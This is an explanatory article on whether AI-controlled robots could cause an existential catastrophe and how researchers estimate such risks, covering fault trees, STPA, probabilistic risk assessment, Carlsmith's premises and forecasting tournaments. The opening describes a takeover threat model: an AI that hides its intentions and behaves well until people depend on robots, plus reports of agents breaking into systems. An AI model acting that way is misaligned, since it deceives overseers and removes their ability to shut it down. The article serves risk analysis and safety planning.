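A robot with two hours of battery life can do a great deal of damage before it needs recharging. People who are still trying to find out who is attacking them may not agree to a shutdown in that time, and officials may hesitate because a shutdown could kill people. By the time they act, the attack may have damaged the communications and power supplies they need.

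More importantly, the advantages that people have today may not last. If robots maintained the grid and made the spare parts, people could no longer count on being able to cut off the robots' power or parts. Companies might also have removed local manual controls to save money, or nobody might remember how to use them. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to behave well until people had lost these advantages. If it did, people would detect the danger late because there would have been few earlier signs, and stopping the robots might then mean shutting down their own food supply.

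This argument assumes that an AI could hide its intentions for years while people tested it, repaired it and relied on it. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents are evidence that agents sometimes misbehave long before they could take over anything, and that developers can catch them. But nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed, and catching reckless agents doesn't show that people would catch one that hid its intentions and waited.

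### Speed and dependence

A fast attack could kill thousands of people before anyone reacted, but speed is a weaker argument for the risk of extinction. To threaten humanity's existence, robots alone would have to keep attacking for months or years, long enough for their limited batteries, spare parts and numbers to put them at a disadvantage. The exception would be a short attack that started something that could continue without the robots, such as a deadly pandemic.

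Dependence on robots is the more serious problem for human control because it weakens several barriers at once. Officials are slower to order a shutdown, the shutdown does more harm, and fewer people can do the robots' work during the recovery. With the robots of 2026, people would almost certainly regain control. This would be much less certain if robots ran the systems that people need to fight back.

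People can measure this change as it happens. A hospital, a port or a power company could switch off its robots for a day under controlled conditions, record which services stopped, and count how many its staff could restart by hand. If the number fell from one year to the next, the organisation would know, while it still had time to train people, that it was becoming less able to manage without robots.

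## How do researchers estimate the likelihood of such a scenario?

Researchers cannot estimate the likelihood from past frequency because robots have never caused an existential catastrophe. For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, they can use humanity's survival so far as evidence. *Extinction of the human species* cites a study that used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of natural extinction below one in 870,000 per year. Even that record may be a poor guide to modern civilisation, which has weaknesses that early humans did not.

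Capable AI robots have no track record to estimate from, so researchers either break the route to catastrophe into smaller events they know more about or ask well-informed people for their judgement. Neither RAND's extinction study nor its role-playing exercise produced a probability.

### Scoring one failure at a time

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of a machine's parts. For each part, a team writes down every way it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. The team then typically scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. The method requires people who know the machine well and, ideally, records of past breakdowns.

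FMEA scores work badly for extreme events. Suppose a team gives a slipping gripper 4 for severity, 7 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 84. It gives a fault that could turn a whole fleet against people 10, 1 and 8, which multiply to 80. The gripper ranks as more urgent because a scale that stops at 10 can't show how much worse the other fault is, so careful teams review the most severe failures separately. FMEA also considers failures mostly one at a time, whereas an existential catastrophe would require many barriers to fail together.

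### Working backwards from a disaster

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause until the remaining events are simple enough to estimate. Causes meet at an AND gate if all of them are necessary, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. They meet at an OR gate if any one is enough, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. Both calculations assume that the causes are independent.

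Here is a small tree for an intruder who controls a fleet of household robots for more than a day. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | What it requires | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder gets in | A breach of the update service (2%) OR a flaw in the cloud service (3%) | 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9% |
| Nobody stops the robots | The manufacturer's stop command fails (10%) AND owners can't switch the robots off (20%) | 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% |
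| The intruder keeps control for a day | Both of the events above | 0.049 × 0.02 = 0.1% |

The intruder would succeed about once in 1,000 years. But if the stop command travels through the update service, anyone who breaches that service can also block the command. The annual chance of success through the update service is then 2% × 20%, or 0.4%. The cloud flaw adds about 0.06%, for a total of 0.46%, or about once in 220 years. The original estimates for the separate parts were correct, but the analyst had missed a connection between them.

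A fault tree can include only the causes someone has thought of. The top event in this tree is also only an early step towards a catastrophe. A tree for extinction would need many more gates, and most of the numbers near the top would be guesses.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to analyze accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls what, from regulators and manufacturers down to a robot's software and motors, including the commands sent down and the information sent back.

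For each command, analysts ask whether harm could result if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or late, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. A command to stop every hospital robot, for example, could be dangerous if it came while the robots were lifting patients, or if the manufacturer cancelled it before repairing the fault. The analysts then look for reasons why a controller might make that mistake, such as having out-of-date information.

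STPA suits accidents like the San Francisco blackout. An engineer who tested Waymo's cars one by one might have found nothing wrong with their requests for help, because the problem was that so many cars sent them at once.

STPA needs a good description of the system but no failure rates, so engineers can use it on robots that don't exist yet. It produces a list of dangerous situations and safety requirements, but no probability. It can also miss a danger if the diagram of the system is incomplete. For example, an AI that deceived its supervisors or found its own way to send commands would create connections missing from the diagram.

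### Adapting the methods of nuclear engineers to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines several of these methods to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of events that could damage a reactor core. They can use event trees, which trace an initial fault forwards to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. The method works well for pumps and valves because engineers have data on how often these parts fail.

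Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why AI is harder to assess. Engineers can't divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways nobody anticipated. They compare the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

In one version of this analysis, assessors list the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, and ask what new harm would become possible. They consider harm from competence as well as from failure, because a robot that plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plans may be more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

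Assessors trace a route from the AI system to the harm and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. In a simple case, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Test results can inform individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that doesn't mean the chance of disaster is 30%, because the result is only partial evidence about one step.

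Assessors choose from nine broad probability bands rather than giving exact figures. The highest band runs from one in ten to certainty, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate.

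This rule makes a team less likely to overlook a danger, but it also makes the result a cautious estimate rather than a best guess. Similarly, the summary shows only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. Ten scenarios at the same level would look no worse in the summary than one, although a separate table counts them.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, hard to check and perhaps not fully reproducible. They also say that researchers still need ways to model failures that affect many AI systems at once. This gap is serious for robots because they have so much in common.

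### Long chains and many routes

When a scenario requires several steps, the number of steps matters less than how likely each one is. Six necessary steps with a 50% chance each have a 1.6% chance of all happening (0.5 to the power of 6), but at 90% each, the chance is 53%. People who doubt that AI robots threaten humanity often stress how many things would have to go wrong.

People who are alarmed about AI often stress how many routes could lead to catastrophe. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

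Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, and the results change a great deal if they aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each of the six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of all six happening is now about 27%, because the same development makes every step more likely.

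Suppose that none of the ten routes can succeed unless robots can keep AI running without people, and that there is a 2% chance they can. If they can, each route has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 2%, because the same obstacle usually blocks all ten.

| | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Six necessary steps, 50% each | 1.6% | 27% |
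| Ten possible routes, 1% each | 9.6% | 2% |

Sceptics who multiply many small probabilities may underestimate the danger if they forget that one success makes the next more likely, while alarmed people may overestimate it if they separately count ten scenarios that all depend on the same unlikely development. To settle the dispute, both sides would have to examine what the steps and routes have in common. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route, but that an analyst must check the other routes and any shared weaknesses before claiming that the overall risk is low.

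The likelihood of an existential catastrophe involving robots depends on which outcome is being estimated. Most routes to extinction require machines that can operate without people, so their probabilities are not independent. A robot-backed dictatorship could arise without such machines.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One of the best-known estimates comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He estimated the probability of six premises by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below is an assessment of what capable robots might change, and is not his.

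| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | Possible effect of robots |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | Little |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Slightly higher, if physical jobs reward independent planning |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that will | 40% | Unclear, because developers train robot models differently from chatbots |
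| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Higher, because they could act physically |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | Much higher, if robots could replace the people AI depends on |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so the original figures are out of date, but they are still useful for showing how much robots could matter. If robots raised the fifth premise from 40% to 60% and changed nothing else, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Even if they made that premise certain, the total would be only 13%, because the AI would still have to exist, be misaligned and seek power.

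Carlsmith did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

He also knew the objections to multiplying many premises. When people judge later premises, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list produces a lower answer. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak confirmation because he was already used to his first answer.

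A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith treated the product as a lower bound for power-seeking AI. He left out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The chance of a permanent, worldwide dictatorship enforced by obedient robots would therefore have to be added to his figure.

### What experts and forecasters predict

Another method is to ask people for their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the best-known attempt, a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. They included experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead.

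In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups closer together, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they didn't converge. Prizes are a weak incentive here because nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Humanity's survival would also provide little evidence about which estimate was better.

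The institute has now checked the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

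The results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters who predicted the short term well were about as worried about extinction as the others. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. AI robots combine software, which advanced faster than forecasters expected, with heavy equipment, which in these cases advanced more slowly.

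The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its mind much after long discussion. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes could happen.

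The institute's newer surveys use a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the 2026 results. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups are now close, but their forecasts use a definition that covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so an AI could meet it without a robot that can repair a power line. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, but such a catastrophe need not be existential.

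Small changes in wording can also change the answers. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, but 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement of the risk.

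### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A very low estimate can be misleading even if every calculation is correct, because it may rest on a false assumption. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to allow for errors in a risk analysis in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total chance of a disaster is its chance if the analysis is sound, multiplied by the chance that the analysis is sound, plus its chance if the analysis is flawed, multiplied by the chance that the analysis is flawed.

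Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from robots at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then (0.95 × 0.000001) + (0.05 × 0.001), or about one in 20,000. This is roughly 50 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the analysis had given 10% instead, the same allowance for error would have lowered the estimate only to 9.5%.

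An analyst who justifies a one-in-a-million estimate by listing many unlikely steps also has to show that the list is very unlikely to contain an error. Allowing for such errors can't establish a high risk either, because it requires a guess about how likely the catastrophe would be if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to how often analyses are flawed, but there is no comparable guide to how likely the catastrophe would be if they were.

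### Should policymakers see a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers shouldn't rely on these estimates, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from. Their estimates therefore amount to personal judgement, which a number can make look like a measurement. People also repeat a number more readily than its caveats. For example, some quote Carlsmith's 5% without his range of 1% to 40%.

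The usual reply is that a government can't avoid judging the likelihood, because doing nothing is also a decision. Carlsmith writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. Suppose putting an independent off switch in every humanoid would cost $100 million a year, and a failure of the whole fleet would do $100 billion of damage. On cost alone, the switches are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of such a failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. A minister who rejects them as too expensive is acting as if the reduction would be smaller, even if the minister has never estimated it.

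This reply is convincing for ordinary disasters but less so for extinction. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that even a chance well below 1% can justify action when the harm would be enormous. But if the harm is large enough, the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction based on almost any guess. It is probably best to use the estimates to compare safety measures and find where people disagree, rather than to announce one overall probability. For example, if an off switch is worth installing at every probability between 0.1% and 10%, people don't need to agree on a figure within that range to support it.

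### What should raise or lower an estimate

Anyone who gives a probability should be able to name evidence that would change it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. The answers to a good question are each reasonably likely and lead to very different estimates. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 5% might expect to raise it to 15% if a particular event happens by 2030, which has a 20% chance, and lower it to 2.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates still average 5%.

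It is hard to find questions whose answers would soon narrow the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the two groups, the answer to one of the best questions that could be settled by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between them, on average. Evidence about robots may do more to resolve narrower disagreements, such as whether AI could keep itself running.

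The strongest reason to raise an estimate would be robots maintaining a power station or chip factory, and repairing themselves, for months without their usual human help. Another reason would be an AI agent breaking into robots on its own initiative and using them to do something useful, since researchers have so far seen these abilities only separately. Estimates would also rise if a single flaw gave an intruder control of capable robots from several manufacturers, or if a test showed that a robot behaved well only while people were watching.

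An estimate should fall if realistic drills show that operators can find and stop compromised robots quickly, even after losing their usual network. It should also fall if robots still depend on many skilled people even as the robots become more capable, or if manufacturers install stop mechanisms that independent testers repeatedly fail to disable through software.

A serious attack that people stop within an hour shows both that the attack was possible and that the defences worked, so it might raise the estimated probability of an early step in the scenario and lower that of a later one. A year without any attack is weak evidence of safety while there are only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but it would be much stronger evidence if there were 100 million doing work that people could no longer do themselves.
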